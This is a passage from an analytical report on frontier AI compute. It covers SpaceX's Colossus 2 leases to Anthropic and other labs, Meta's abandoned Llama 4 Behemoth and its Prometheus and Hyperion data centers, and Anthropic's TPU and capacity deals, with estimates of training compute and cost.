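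The deal announced on May 6 was for Colossus 1, but SpaceX disclosed in the prospectus two weeks later that Anthropic would also get capacity at Colossus 2, according to *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026). Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, said the company would add GB200 capacity there throughout June and use the chips mainly for inference. The agreement involves about 325,000 chips, according to 凤凰网. Subtracting the 220,000 or so at Colossus 1 leaves roughly 100,000, which is close to the 110,000 GB200s in the first Colossus 2 cluster. Anthropic therefore seems to have taken over nearly all of that cluster, about eight months after xAI switched it on.

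*Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that on May 28 Musk described the deal as a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice on both sides and wrote, "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's". A landlord who only wanted rent would have asked for a long lease. SpaceX gave up some security to keep the right to take the chips back, which suggests that in May it still expected Grok to need them.

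It later gave up part of that right. Anthropic filed for its own share sale in October, and its prospectus describes two agreements with SpaceX worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery.

| | Terms in SpaceX's filing, June 2026 | Terms in Anthropic's filing, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly price | $1.25 billion | about $3.1 billion at full delivery |
| Earliest notice | about August 2026 | January 2027 and March 2027 |
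| Earliest exit | early November 2026 | early April and end of May 2027 |

At the June price of about $3,850 a month per chip, $3.1 billion would pay for around 800,000 chips. The two Memphis sites had about 670,000 in the summer. Either Anthropic now pays considerably more per chip, or the contract includes buildings that SpaceX hadn't finished. Either way, SpaceX agreed to give up the capacity until the spring of 2027, when it expected to be finishing Grok 5 and starting on its next model.

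Anthropic also had reasons to want a short commitment. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes the SpaceX capacity as a bridge until cheaper long-term supply arrives. *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (Alderson, 2026) reports that by spring Anthropic was so short of chips that it made subscribers' allowances run out faster at busy hours. (A REIT is a company that owns property and earns its income from rent.) Alderson thought the leases probably reflected a real shortage of compute, SpaceX's skill at building data centers quickly, and a wish to show revenue before the share sale.

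### Colossus 2's other tenants

Anthropic was the first of several tenants. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX also had an agreement with Google. According to Wccftech, a hardware site, that deal mainly concerns Colossus 2. Reflection, a startup that builds open models, pays $150 million a month for GB300s there and can leave on 90 days' notice after the first three months. At Anthropic's average price, $150 million a month would rent about 40,000 chips. Cursor also ran RL for its Composer models there, according to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, but SpaceX agreed in June to buy Cursor's maker for $60 billion, so Cursor's use is better counted as SpaceX's own.

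Wccftech asks why SpaceX would rent out chips if Grok needed them to compete. Grok may not have needed them all. Of the 440,000 chips at Colossus 2 in the summer, Anthropic would have had about 100,000 and Reflection 40,000, leaving about 300,000 for SpaceX and Google. If Google took half of those, SpaceX would have kept about 150,000, fewer than one of Musk's buildings holds. In 90 days, those chips could still do a pretraining run of about 8.8e26 FLOP, which is four times GPT-4.5's compute and one and a half times what Astra's 100,000 chips could have done in the same time. SpaceX would have fewer chips if Anthropic's share has grown since the summer, and more if new buildings have been added.

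SpaceX could rent out more than half of Colossus 2 and still have more chips for a single run than OpenAI is known to have used for one. This fits poorly with the view that the site is one giant pretraining machine. SpaceX bought dense networks for all the buildings that opened first, then let other companies use much of that capacity for work that doesn't need such networks.

The rent is also lucrative. Epoch AI estimates that the equipment at Colossus 1 and in the first Colossus 2 cluster cost $22 billion. Anthropic's rent of $1.25 billion a month would cover that in about 18 months, before power and staff costs. Musk couldn't have counted on this in February 2025, when land clearing began and cloud providers were serving Grok for xAI. SemiAnalysis, writing during Colossus 2's construction, treated it as capacity for a single training cluster and expected it to be training large models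 by early 2026. The leases show that the investment turned out to be easy to hedge, but they are weak evidence of what xAI expected when it invested.

### How much the bet proves

Colossus 2 is the clearest bet on pretraining scale among the gigawatt sites. xAI separated training from inference in the wiring, told investors that larger models could bring a step change, and started runs of 6 and 10 trillion parameters after GPT-4.5 had disappointed most of the industry. No other lab has publicly done all three.

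But Colossus 2 is largely one person's bet. Musk founded xAI, runs SpaceX and, according to the prospectus, controls the outcome of shareholder votes. At OpenAI or Google, anyone proposing a gigawatt site has to persuade executives and researchers who disagree about where the returns are. Musk didn't have to persuade anyone in the same way, so Colossus 2 is good evidence of what he believes but weaker evidence of what the people training the models believe.

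The prospectus also gives a reason to build that doesn't involve pretraining. SpaceX argues that the value of human-level AI would come from running enormous numbers of copies of it, which would take vast amounts of computing power. A company that believed this would want Colossus 2 even if making base models bigger stopped improving them, though it wouldn't need so much fiber in three of the four buildings.

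The lack of a Grok 5 weakens the case less than it seems to. SpaceX hasn't shown that a 6-trillion-parameter model is better or found that it isn't, and 凤凰网 argues that one model could not settle the matter. The delay does show that buying the chips was easier than putting them to use. xAI had the largest single training site of any lab for much of 2025 and 2026, by Musk's account, and it spent a good part of that time rewriting its software.

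Meanwhile, continuing to pretrain has become more expensive. At the June rate, using one 220,000-chip building for a 90-day pretraining run means giving up about $2.5 billion in rent, and probably more, since those chips are newer than most of the ones Anthropic leased. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November, renting out chips brought in more than half of SpaceX's revenue. Musk had warned that renting might be more profitable than developing new AI, threatened to fire engineers who wasted GPUs, and pushed aside internal projects such as the image generator Grok Imagine. From January 2027, SpaceX can give Anthropic notice and take back the first block of chips. Giving up that rent to train a larger Grok would be stronger evidence of belief in pretraining than building the site was.

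## Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth

Meta got further with its giant model, Llama 4 Behemoth, than xAI has with Grok 5. According to press reports, Meta finished training Behemoth in 2025, found the results disappointing and dropped the model without releasing it. Meta then increased its AI spending. Whether that spending reflects a belief in pretraining depends on what Meta's leaders thought had gone wrong with the model.

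### What Meta announced

Meta previewed Behemoth on April 5, 2025, five weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4.5. According to Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), the model has nearly 2 trillion parameters, 288 billion of them active. Meta pretrained it on 32,000 GPUs with more than 30 trillion tokens of text, images and video, over twice as much data as for Llama 3.

Meta used Behemoth mainly to teach two smaller models, Scout and Maverick, which it released that day. Each has 17 billion active parameters. A student model learns both which token actually came next and the probabilities its teacher gave to all the others, which carry more information. Meta trained Maverick alongside Behemoth on mostly the same data, so it could reuse predictions Behemoth was already making.

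Meta said that Behemoth beat GPT-4.5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics tests. But it claimed to lead only among models that don't reason in steps, a group that excludes o1 and o3-mini. Outsiders couldn't check the scores because Meta never released the model. Epoch AI concluded that Behemoth did not clearly outperform the best models from competing labs.

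### A big model from a modest run

Behemoth had far more parameters than Meta's earlier models, but the run that produced it wasn't much larger. At 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, the sum is:

6 × 288e9 × 30e12 ≈ 5.2e25 FLOP

Epoch AI gives the same figure, which it calls preliminary. The figure is only 1.4 times the compute Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, its largest previous model.

| Run | Training compute | Compared with Behemoth |
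|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's base model for R1 | 3.3e24 FLOP | 0.06 times |
| GPT-4 | 2.1e25 FLOP | 0.4 times |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8e25 FLOP | 0.7 times |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 5.2e25 FLOP | 1 |
| GPT-4.5, inferred from test scores | 6.4e25 FLOP | 1.2 times |
| GPT-4.5, by Karpathy's figure | 2.1e26 FLOP | 4 times |
| 100,000 H100s for 90 days at Behemoth's speed | 3.0e26 FLOP | 6 times |
| Grok 3 | 4.6e26 FLOP | 9 times |

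Behemoth probably had about a quarter of GPT-4.5's compute. Epoch AI's estimate, based on OpenAI's chips and the length of the run, allows for anything from an eighth to a little over half.

Meta could have trained Behemoth on a much larger scale. In October 2024, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told investors that the Llama 4 models were training on a cluster "bigger than 100k H100s" (*Third Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call*, 2024). Behemoth used 32,000 GPUs, less than a third of that. Meta reported that each GPU sustained 390 trillion operations per second, about a fifth of an H100's peak speed on 8-bit numbers. At that rate, the training would take 48 days. The whole cluster could have done about six times as much computation in 90 days.

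Meta hasn't explained why it used so few chips. It must have used some of the others for Scout, Maverick, experiments and failed runs, and its engineers may not have been able to run a larger job reliably.

The cluster of 100,000 H100s was only part of Meta's computing capacity, much of which ranks posts and chooses advertisements. Meta (2025) told investors that most of its capital spending that year would go to this core business. Constellation Research's *Meta ups its 2025 spending on AI, data centers* reports that one advertising model trained on thousands of GPUs and that Meta couldn't meet its own demand for compute. Meta's spending and total chip count are therefore poor guides to the compute behind its language models.

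The compute that Llama did receive also gave it little advantage. Behemoth's training run used about 16 times as much compute as the one for DeepSeek's base model, but Meta claimed only that Maverick, which was distilled from Behemoth, roughly matched DeepSeek's model on reasoning and coding. Maverick has less than half as many active parameters, which makes it cheaper to run, but DeepSeek trained its model without a teacher of Behemoth's size.

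### From delay to cancellation

Meta had planned to release Behemoth in April 2025, then moved it to June. In mid-May the Wall Street Journal reported that the model would not come out until the fall or later, because engineers were struggling to improve it. Reuters' *Meta delays release of its 'Behemoth' AI model, WSJ reports* (2025) reported that some employees doubted it improved enough on earlier versions to be worth releasing. Nusca's *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (2025) reported that senior executives blamed the team that had built Llama 4.

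Zuckerberg then reorganized Meta's AI work. In June, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and made Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang chief AI officer. Wang took charge of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, which absorbed all of Meta's AI teams.

In July the New York Times reported that Behemoth's training was complete but that testing had stopped when the new unit started work, according to Business Ghana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness*. Wang and a few others had discussed replacing it with a closed model, one that outsiders can't download. By August they had abandoned Behemoth and begun a new model from scratch, according to Slashdot's *Mark Zuckerberg Plans To Shake Up Meta's AI Efforts, Again* (2025), which summarizes a later Times report. Meta also broke up its generative AI team and split its AI staff into four groups for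 research, training, products and infrastructure. Huang covers the repeated restructuring in *Meta Plans Fourth Restructuring of AI Efforts in Six Months*.

Most of this comes from unnamed employees, some of whom had reason to blame colleagues, but the outcome isn't in doubt. Llama 4 had fallen significantly behind, and Meta's next models, which appeared in April 2026, were meant to help it catch up, according to Axios' *Meta to open source versions of its next AI models* (2026).

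### What may have gone wrong

Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou give the most detailed diagnosis in *Meta Superintelligence* (SemiAnalysis, July 2025). They present it as their belief and name no sources.

Patel and colleagues start with attention, the part of a language model that lets each token draw on earlier ones. Comparing every token with all the earlier ones takes about 5 billion comparisons in a text of 100,000 tokens, and doubling the length quadruples the number. Meta reportedly reduced the number by dividing the text into chunks and having most layers compare tokens only within a chunk. With chunks of 10,000 tokens, the same text would take about 500 million comparisons. But in those layers, the first token of each chunk has no earlier tokens to draw on. A few layers still covered the whole text, but Patel and colleagues think these were not enough for a model that has to reason over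 many pages. Other labs avoid these gaps by using a window that slides forward with each token.

Meta advertised Scout as able to take in 10 million tokens at once, so it wanted to handle long texts. The claim that chunking damaged Behemoth's reasoning is harder to assess. Patel and colleagues suspect that Meta didn't have the right tests to notice the problem.

Their next explanation concerns the model's experts, sub-networks that each handle some of the tokens. A router matches tokens to experts in one of two ways. In token choice routing, it sends each token to the expert that suits it best, so popular experts get too many tokens while others learn little. In expert choice routing, it gives each expert the same number of tokens, choosing those that suit that expert best. With 128,000 tokens and 16 experts, each expert would get 8,000. This keeps all the chips equally busy, but some tokens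 go to several experts and others to none.

Expert choice also causes problems when the model generates text. During training, the router can compare a token with later ones, but during generation those tokens don't exist yet. Models trained with expert choice therefore usually finish training with token choice. Patel and colleagues say Meta made this switch partway through the run and ended up with a worse model than if it had used token choice throughout, but they don't cite a second Behemoth trained that way, which the comparison would require.

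Meta also reportedly changed its training data during the run, from public collections of web pages to pages gathered by its own crawler. Its engineers had never cleaned data from that crawler on such a scale and struggled to remove duplicates. Duplicates waste compute because a model learns less from text it has already seen. *Life After Llama* reports that critics accused Meta of letting benchmark answers into Llama 4's training data. If the critics were right, Llama 4's published scores were too high.

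Patel and colleagues are less reliable on the amount of data. They seem to mean that Behemoth needed three to four times the 15 trillion tokens used for Llama 3, or 45 to 60 trillion, whereas Meta said more than 30 trillion. Their amounts would raise Behemoth's compute to between 7.8e25 and 1.0e26 FLOP, still at most half of GPT-4.5's by Karpathy's figure.

Their last explanation may account for the others. Before a large run, a lab normally trains small models that differ in one feature, then repeats the comparison at larger sizes. Meta reportedly added some features without doing this, and nobody in charge chose among several competing research directions. Meta did have a method for carrying settings such as learning rates from small models to large ones, but that method can't show whether a new kind of attention harms reasoning.

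Even careful labs make mistakes, as OpenAI did when it tested GPT-4.5 during development on internal code that it assumed the model had never seen. The results looked promising until the team realized that employees had copied parts of that code from public sources, so the model was partly reproducing code it had memorized.

Reinforcement learning was probably a problem as well. Behemoth has 17 times as many active parameters as Maverick, so each token of a rollout takes about 17 times as much compute. Meta said it had to rebuild its RL system for a model this size, and that the new system was about ten times as efficient. The Decoder's *Meta's Behemoth AI model delay signals struggles to match new paradigms* also linked the delay to newer training methods.

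### Does Behemoth count against scale?

Behemoth is weak evidence that pretraining has stopped yielding gains, because Meta trained it with only 1.4 times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B. By McGrew's logarithmic rule, that increase should bring only about a seventh of the gain from a tenfold increase. Better data and a more efficient design should have added to that, but employees who expected a leap because Behemoth was five times the size of Llama 3.1 405B were mistakenly judging by parameter count instead of compute.

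A better argument against scale is that large runs are risky. If a lab can't tell from small experiments whether a design will work, it may tie up tens of thousands of chips and learn only at the end that it chose badly. A lab has to allow for that when deciding on its next run, even if it's confident that a well-executed run would be worthwhile. OpenAI and Meta both produced very large models in early 2025 that disappointed, and both then turned to something else.

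On the other hand, Meta had already traced a similar failure to a model's design. Its chief financial officer, Susan Li, told investors in October 2024 that Meta's recommendation systems had once stopped improving beyond a certain size. Inspired by the scaling of language models, its engineers developed designs that learned more from much larger datasets, which led people to spend more time watching Facebook videos. An executive who remembered this would be slow to conclude from one bad model that larger models don't help.

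The explanations from Patel and colleagues, if they are right, also suggest that the training recipe was at fault. But it's easy to find faults in a run after it has failed, and the same choices might have been praised if Behemoth had done well. Nobody has published a test that separates the effects of attention, routing and data. The recipe is the more likely cause mainly because the increase in compute was so small.

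### What Meta's leaders did next

Meta's leaders seem to have blamed Behemoth's problems on the training recipe and the people. On April 30, 2025, less than a month after previewing Behemoth, Meta raised its planned capital spending for the year from $60–65 billion to $64–72 billion. Fortune (2025) noted that Meta had raised its plans for at least the third quarter in a row, while Microsoft was easing off slightly.

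Behemoth's 48 days on 32,000 GPUs come to about 37 million GPU-hours, or $74 million at $2 an hour. The midpoint of Meta's spending plan rose by $5.5 billion, about 74 times as much. But Meta attributed the rise partly to more expensive hardware, and most of the year's budget still went to the core business. Li had also said that Meta wanted AI capacity it could put to other uses. The raised budget shows that the disappointment didn't deter Meta, but not that it planned larger pretraining runs.

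Starting a new model from scratch is better evidence of belief in pretraining returns. Meta was considering other companies' models for its products, so it could have stopped competing and kept its chips for advertising. By December, according to Slashdot's *Meta's New AI Superstars Are Chafing Against the Rest of the Company*, managers were arguing over whether Wang's team should try to catch up with OpenAI and Google or improve Meta's advertising and social media.

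In July 2026 SemiAnalysis reported that most of Meta's additional computing capacity was going to Wang's superintelligence unit, though the existing business still used a substantial share. Meta also invested heavily in RL. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin et al., 2026) reports that about 3,000 Meta engineers now work full-time creating RL tasks and environments, compared with the equivalent of 4,800 full-time experts on Mercor, a company that sells such data to AI labs.

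## Meta's Prometheus and Hyperion sites

Wang's unit replaced Behemoth with a family of models called Muse. Meta trained the strongest of them at Prometheus, a group of data centers in New Albany, Ohio, that it began hurriedly expanding around the time Behemoth ran into trouble. A much bigger site, Hyperion, is under construction in Louisiana. Meta therefore increased its investment in AI just after its largest run failed, which few companies do without some confidence in the next run. But Meta could also lose little money if the investment failed, because its advertising business uses AI chips on an enormous scale.

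### Tents and gas turbines at Prometheus

Meta broke ground on its first New Albany data center in 2017. Land clearing for the oldest buildings now in Prometheus began in April 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, according to Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, so Meta can't have designed them with the arguments of 2025 in mind. The rushed part of the site is newer, and satellite images from June 1, 2025, about two weeks after the press reported Behemoth's delay, show crews clearing land for its buildings. Six weeks later, according to Bloomberg's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Will Build Gigawatt-Size Data Centers* (2025), Zuckerberg announced the site's name and said it would come online in 2026.

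To save time, Meta put many of the chips in weatherproof tents. According to Data Centre Magazine (2026), the tents use prefabricated power and cooling modules and have no backup diesel generators, so Meta gave up some reliability to build faster. Meta also rents space in buildings owned by the data center companies QTS and Vantage. Two 200-megawatt gas plants supply power directly to the first 12 tents. The pipeline company Williams builds and runs the plants under a ten-year agreement that Meta can extend, according to Cleanview, an energy data company.

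Epoch AI estimates that Prometheus uses Nvidia B300 chips. The last column below adds 40% overhead, as for the other sites.

| Date | What had opened | H100-equivalents | IT power | Facility power at peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | First buildings | 87,000 | 76 MW | 0.11 GW |
| January 2026 | All of buildings 1 to 6 | 419,000 | 368 MW | 0.52 GW |
| August 2026 | 4 tents | 536,000 | 471 MW | 0.66 GW |
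| November 2026 (projected) | 8 more tents | 770,000 | 676 MW | 0.95 GW |
| July 2027 (projected) | 3 Vantage buildings | 989,000 | 868 MW | 1.22 GW |
| July 2028 (projected) | Last 6 tents | 1,164,000 | 1,022 MW | 1.43 GW |

The August figure rests on unusually direct evidence, a drone's infrared video. It showed hot roof vents on four of the six southern tents and turbines running at about 69% of the southern plant's capacity, which is what four of the six tents would need. By these estimates, Prometheus drew about two-thirds of a gigawatt when Meta called it "gigawatt-scale" in October, and will pass a gigawatt in early 2027.

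A lack of power is holding the site back. All 12 northern tents looked finished in August, but none had electricity, and Epoch AI expects six of them to wait until 2028 for a third gas plant. Meta evidently thought the cheap shells were worth building years before it could use them.

Meta built the tents without diesel generators, which hints that it wanted them for training. A training run that loses power can restart from its last saved state, whereas chatbot users notice an outage at once. But Meta could send users' requests to another site if the tents lost power, and it has since added some protection. Epoch AI has spotted batteries beside the southern plant and three small diesel generators running in the north.

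### Could the whole site work on one model?

Each tent holds about 29,000 H100-equivalents, and the first six buildings average about 70,000 each. At 30% utilization for 90 days, neither a single tent nor a single building of that size is big enough for a frontier pretraining run.

| Chips working together | H100-equivalents | Pretraining compute | Compared with Behemoth | Compared with GPT-4.5 |
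|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tent | 29,000 | 6.8e25 FLOP | 1.3 times | 0.3 times |
| An average early building | 70,000 | 1.6e26 FLOP | 3 times | 0.8 times |
| Buildings 1 to 6 | 419,000 | 9.7e26 FLOP | 19 times | 4.6 times |
| Prometheus, August 2026 | 536,000 | 1.2e27 FLOP | 24 times | 6 times |
| Hyperion's first phase (projected) | 4,143,000 | 9.6e27 FLOP | 180 times | 46 times |

Meta would have to join several buildings to go well beyond GPT-4.5, which shouldn't be hard within one business park. Even Microsoft's planned 700-mile link could carry the gradient of a Behemoth-sized model in about a tenth of a second. Rachel Peterson, Meta's vice president of data centers, has called Prometheus and Hyperion "superclusters", a word that usually implies a shared network, though companies use it loosely. The use of separate buildings is therefore little evidence against giant runs, but it makes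 Prometheus weaker evidence for them than Microsoft's Fairwater sites, where Microsoft arranged whole halls around the cables.

### The Muse models

Meta released Muse Spark on April 8, 2026. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes how Meta spent nine months rebuilding pretraining, with changes to the model's architecture, optimization and data. To measure the progress, researchers trained a series of small models with the new recipe and fitted a scaling law, a curve that relates training compute to performance. The new recipe needed less than a tenth as many FLOP as Llama 4 Maverick's recipe to reach the same performance.

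SemiAnalysis thought Meta had skipped these small-scale comparisons for Behemoth. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta now follows a "scaling ladder", in which each generation has to validate the last before Meta trains the next. This plan suggests that Meta expects to keep scaling, and the company said in April that larger models were already in development.

A tenfold efficiency gain lets a lab match an old model with a tenth of the compute, or use the same compute to train a much better one. If Maverick saw as many tokens as Behemoth, its pretraining took about 3e24 FLOP. Matching it would take a tenth of that, which Prometheus could do in half an hour at its August size. A 90-day run on the first six buildings would instead be equivalent to about 1e28 FLOP under the old recipe, if the gain still holds in models far larger than the ones Meta tested. Llama 4's recipe was also a poor baseline,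 so some of the gain comes from correcting earlier mistakes.

According to The Decoder, Meta's Maverick scored 18 on the Artificial Analysis index at launch, and the testing firm judged that Muse Spark closed the gap to the frontier in one release. Spark still trailed Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on a test of office work. Meta did not disclose where it trained Spark or how many FLOPs the training used in total. It released an upgrade, Muse Spark 1.1, in July.

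Muse Wonder, released on October 12, is the clearest case of a model from one of these sites. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) reports that Meta trained it at Prometheus and describes a larger base model than Spark's. Zuckerberg called it "our first frontier model" in Meta's (2026) third-quarter results. Since the first six buildings supplied most of the site's capacity from January on, a 90-day pretraining run there before the summer could have used at most about 9.7e26 FLOP at 30% utilization. The true figure could be far lower, because Meta credits both pretraining and RL for the model and hasn't said which of them ran in Ohio or on how many chips.

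Meta also published a test of how much the bigger base helped. Its researchers ran Muse Wonder Full, the more capable version, and the older Muse Spark 1.3 at several levels of reasoning effort, on tasks that Meta had targeted in post-training and tasks that it hadn't. As the models thought longer, both improved on the untargeted tasks at a similar rate. But Wonder Full scored higher on them than Spark's trend predicted for a model equally good at the targeted ones. Meta's explanation is that what a model learns in post-training carries over better when the base is stronger.

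If this is right, it's a good reason to keep enlarging base models even when RL improves benchmark scores faster. The evidence is thin. Meta compared only two models, chose the tasks itself, and trained Wonder on a diverse set of long tasks that could also have helped it with unfamiliar work. The test is better evidence of what Meta's researchers believe, since a company that thought pretraining had stopped producing gains would be unlikely to credit its best model's main advantage to pretraining.

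Meta plans to use Wonder to develop specialized models for everyone who uses its assistant, which sounds like Behemoth's earlier role as a teacher model. It already sells a much smaller model, Muse Ember, released in November. According to Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026), Ember matches the best score of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 at about a third of the cost.

### Hyperion

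Hyperion hasn't opened, so none of these models can have been trained there. The site is at Holly Ridge, in rural Richland Parish, Louisiana. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* dates the start of land clearing to December 20, 2024, about two months before OpenAI released GPT-4.5. By April 2026, two buildings had roofs. Epoch AI projects that the first phase will open in January 2028 with 4.1 million H100-equivalents and 1,632 megawatts of IT power, at a cost of $61.8 billion including the chips.

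Meta has since greatly expanded its plan for Hyperion. It announced the site in 2024 as a $10 billion project, and less than two years later *Meta's Hyperion data centre hits $50bn and splits a town* (Stan, 2026) put the cost above $50 billion. The July 2026 expansion would take the site to 5 gigawatts, according to *Meta expands Louisiana data center in $50B AI push, boosting rural community* (Compton, 2026). Epoch AI wrote in September that it had seen no concrete evidence of 5 gigawatts at Holly Ridge alone, but there are signs that Meta is serious about the expansion. *Meta再砸400亿美元，加码路易斯安那州数据中心* (李), an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports that the utility Entergy applied in March to build another 4.5 gigawatts of generation and that Meta has bought about 1,400 acres of neighboring farmland. It gives 2036 as the completion date, which leaves Meta plenty of time to change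 its plans.

Meta's $50 billion almost certainly doesn't include chips. If the 5 gigawatts includes cooling and other overhead, the computing equipment would draw about 3.6 gigawatts. At Epoch AI's $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, the whole site would cost about $136 billion. Servers and networks would account for $93 billion of that, and the remaining $43 billion is close to Meta's figure.

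The announcement commits Meta mainly to buildings and power, and these commitments are hard to reverse. Meta has agreed to pay for ten new Entergy generating plants and to fund 2.5 gigawatts of renewable energy, battery storage and about 240 miles of transmission lines. It is also putting about $1 billion into local roads and water systems. If Meta abandoned the project, it would also lose a cut in local property taxes, which is 60% if it creates 300 well-paid permanent jobs by 2032 and 80% if it creates 500.

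About $42 billion of the first phase's $61.8 billion would go to servers and networks. Meta could buy fewer, buy later or send them to another site, and would lose little unless it had already signed firm orders. Prometheus also combines a long-term power commitment with more flexible spending on chips. Its gas agreement runs for ten years, longer than most AI chips stay competitive, so Meta committed to the power without knowing what kind of computing it would be doing by the end. Neither site's power arrangements depend on anyone running a large pretraining job.

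### What else Meta can do with the chips

Meta earned $63.06 billion of its $64.60 billion revenue from advertising in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites outside estimates that in mid-2025 Meta used about half of its AI computing for models that choose posts and advertisements, and the other half for frontier AI. Meta then shifted toward frontier AI and signed cloud deals with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave for more capacity.

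If the Muse models failed, Meta's advertising business could probably absorb all of Prometheus. Advertising revenue grew 26% in a year, and the business had been short of compute. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If half served recommendations, adding all of Prometheus at its August size would have increased that half by a bit under 50%. Hyperion's first phase would be much harder to absorb, since it would hold about 3.6 times as much computing capacity as the recommendation models had.

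Meta reported that its Muse models lowered the cost of processing content in offline tests, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026). Its spending on frontier models could therefore pay off in its core business even if few people chose its assistant.

Serving that assistant could itself become a large use of compute. Global News' *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* (2026) reported that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in six weeks. If a tenth of the 3.64 billion people who use Meta's apps daily took up the assistant, it would have about 36 times as many users. Zuckerberg told investors that he aims to make Muse ten times as compute-efficient within a year, according to 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事* (2026). That would offset much of the growth in compute use, though greater efficiency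 may also lead people to use Muse more.

Meta's newest option for its capacity is to sell some of it. In July 2026 Bloomberg reported that Meta was building a cloud business to rent out spare AI compute, though the plans could still change, according to The News International's *Meta to launch Cloud business to monetize excess AI computing power* (2026). Meta's shares rose more than 10%. Eight months earlier, they had plunged after Zuckerberg promised more AI spending, according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025). Investors clearly like the buildout better with a buyer for the surplus, which gives Meta a reason to promote the idea. Renting out compute is also an odd plan during a chip shortage. Either Meta expects to have more compute than Muse and advertising need, or it wants the freedom to sell whenever prices are good, as SpaceX did.

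### How much Meta risked

Meta's capital spending has roughly doubled in a year. Its guidance for 2025 was $70 billion to $72 billion (KPRC, 2025), and by October 2026 its guidance for 2026 was $135 billion to $145 billion. In the third quarter Meta spent $34.91 billion, slightly more than its operations brought in, and its free cash flow fell to minus $2.12 billion from plus $10.63 billion a year earlier. It plans to issue non-voting shares in January 2027, partly to fund further investment without changing who controls the company. Zuckerberg holds most of the votes, so the buildout, like Colossus 2, is stronger evidence of the founder's beliefs than of a consensus among researchers.

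Meta didn't need much faith in pretraining to build Prometheus, because its advertising business could use the chips if large base models didn't work out. Even if Zuckerberg saw only a one-in-three chance that a better team could make those models worthwhile, building quickly was reasonable. The failure of Behemoth makes the decision look riskier than it was. Meta's use of the site is stronger evidence of belief in pretraining, since it could have trained a small base model and used the rest of the compute for RL, but it chose to make the base model larger.

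Hyperion is harder to explain as a hedge. Its first phase would hold nearly twice as much computing capacity as all the AI chips Meta owned at the end of 2025. Meta enlarged the plan in July 2026, after its new recipe had worked for Muse Spark and while Wonder was probably in training. Advertising is unlikely to need that much capacity by 2028. Meta must expect much larger models, hundreds of millions of people using Muse every day, or customers for the surplus, and it has prepared for all three.

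## Anthropic's TPU agreement and its other capacity deals

Unlike Meta, Anthropic has no advertising business that could use spare chips, and it rents nearly all its computing capacity from other companies. The chips therefore have to justify their cost through its own customers, research or training runs. Anthropic published figures on all three, first in the October 2026 prospectus for its planned share sale and then in a December post about its pretraining.

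### A million chips from Google

On October 23, 2025, Anthropic announced that it would use up to one million TPUs (tensor processing units), AI chips that Google designs and rents out. Anthropic valued the expansion at "tens of billions of dollars" and expected it to bring well over a gigawatt of capacity online in 2026.

Thomas Kurian, who runs Google's cloud business, said Anthropic chose TPUs for their performance relative to price. Anthropic wanted so many mainly to meet customer demand. It had more than 300,000 business customers, and the number of accounts worth over $100,000 annually had grown nearly sevenfold in a year. It also cited testing and alignment research, the study of how to make models behave as intended. Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, said the capacity would keep the models "at the cutting edge of the industry".

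Anthropic didn't mention pretraining in its announcement, but Google Cloud (2025) described the capacity as a way to "train and serve the next generations of Claude models". Anthropic called Amazon its "primary training partner" and pointed to Project Rainier, a cluster with hundreds of thousands of AI chips across several US data centers. Taken literally, that label means Anthropic planned to do most of its training on Amazon's chips, which would leave more of Google's for serving customers. But Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so the label may have been partly a courtesy.

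### Why a TPU pod suits both jobs

Google installs TPUs in large groups called pods. According to Google's specifications, a pod of Ironwood, its seventh-generation TPU, has 9,216 chips on one fast network. Each chip connects directly to six neighbors in a three-dimensional grid and reaches more distant chips through the ones in between. The chips can exchange data so quickly that software can treat their separate memories, 192 gigabytes each, almost as one pool of 1.77 petabytes. The Nvidia racks at the Fairwater sites have somewhat faster links but join only 72 chips each.

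A network like this suits pretraining because the chips have to combine their gradients at every step. At the 16-bit speed of an Ironwood chip, about 2.3e15 operations per second, one pod running for 90 days at 30% utilization could do a pretraining run of this size:

9,216 × 2.3e15 × 0.30 × 7.8e6 ≈ 5.0e25 FLOP

That is more than twice GPT-4's compute. If all one million TPUs were Ironwoods and could work together, they could do 5.4e27 FLOP in the same time.

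Serving a very large model also takes many closely linked chips. At one byte per parameter, a model with 5 trillion parameters needs 27 Ironwood chips just to hold its parameters. The chips must also store intermediate results for every active conversation, which can take more memory than the model when there are many users and long documents. Google offers Ironwood in groups of 256 chips as well as in full pods, so the chips in one pod could run 36 copies of a model, one per group, or train a new one.

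Anthropic can also move work between Google, Amazon, Nvidia and AMD chips across several clouds, using software it spent years building (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). A TPU order is therefore poor evidence of what Anthropic plans to run on the chips.

### The deals that followed

Over the next year, Anthropic signed for far more capacity than Google had promised in October 2025.

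| Date | Partner | Capacity | Stated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Google | up to 1 million TPUs, well over 1 GW in 2026 | tens of billions of dollars |
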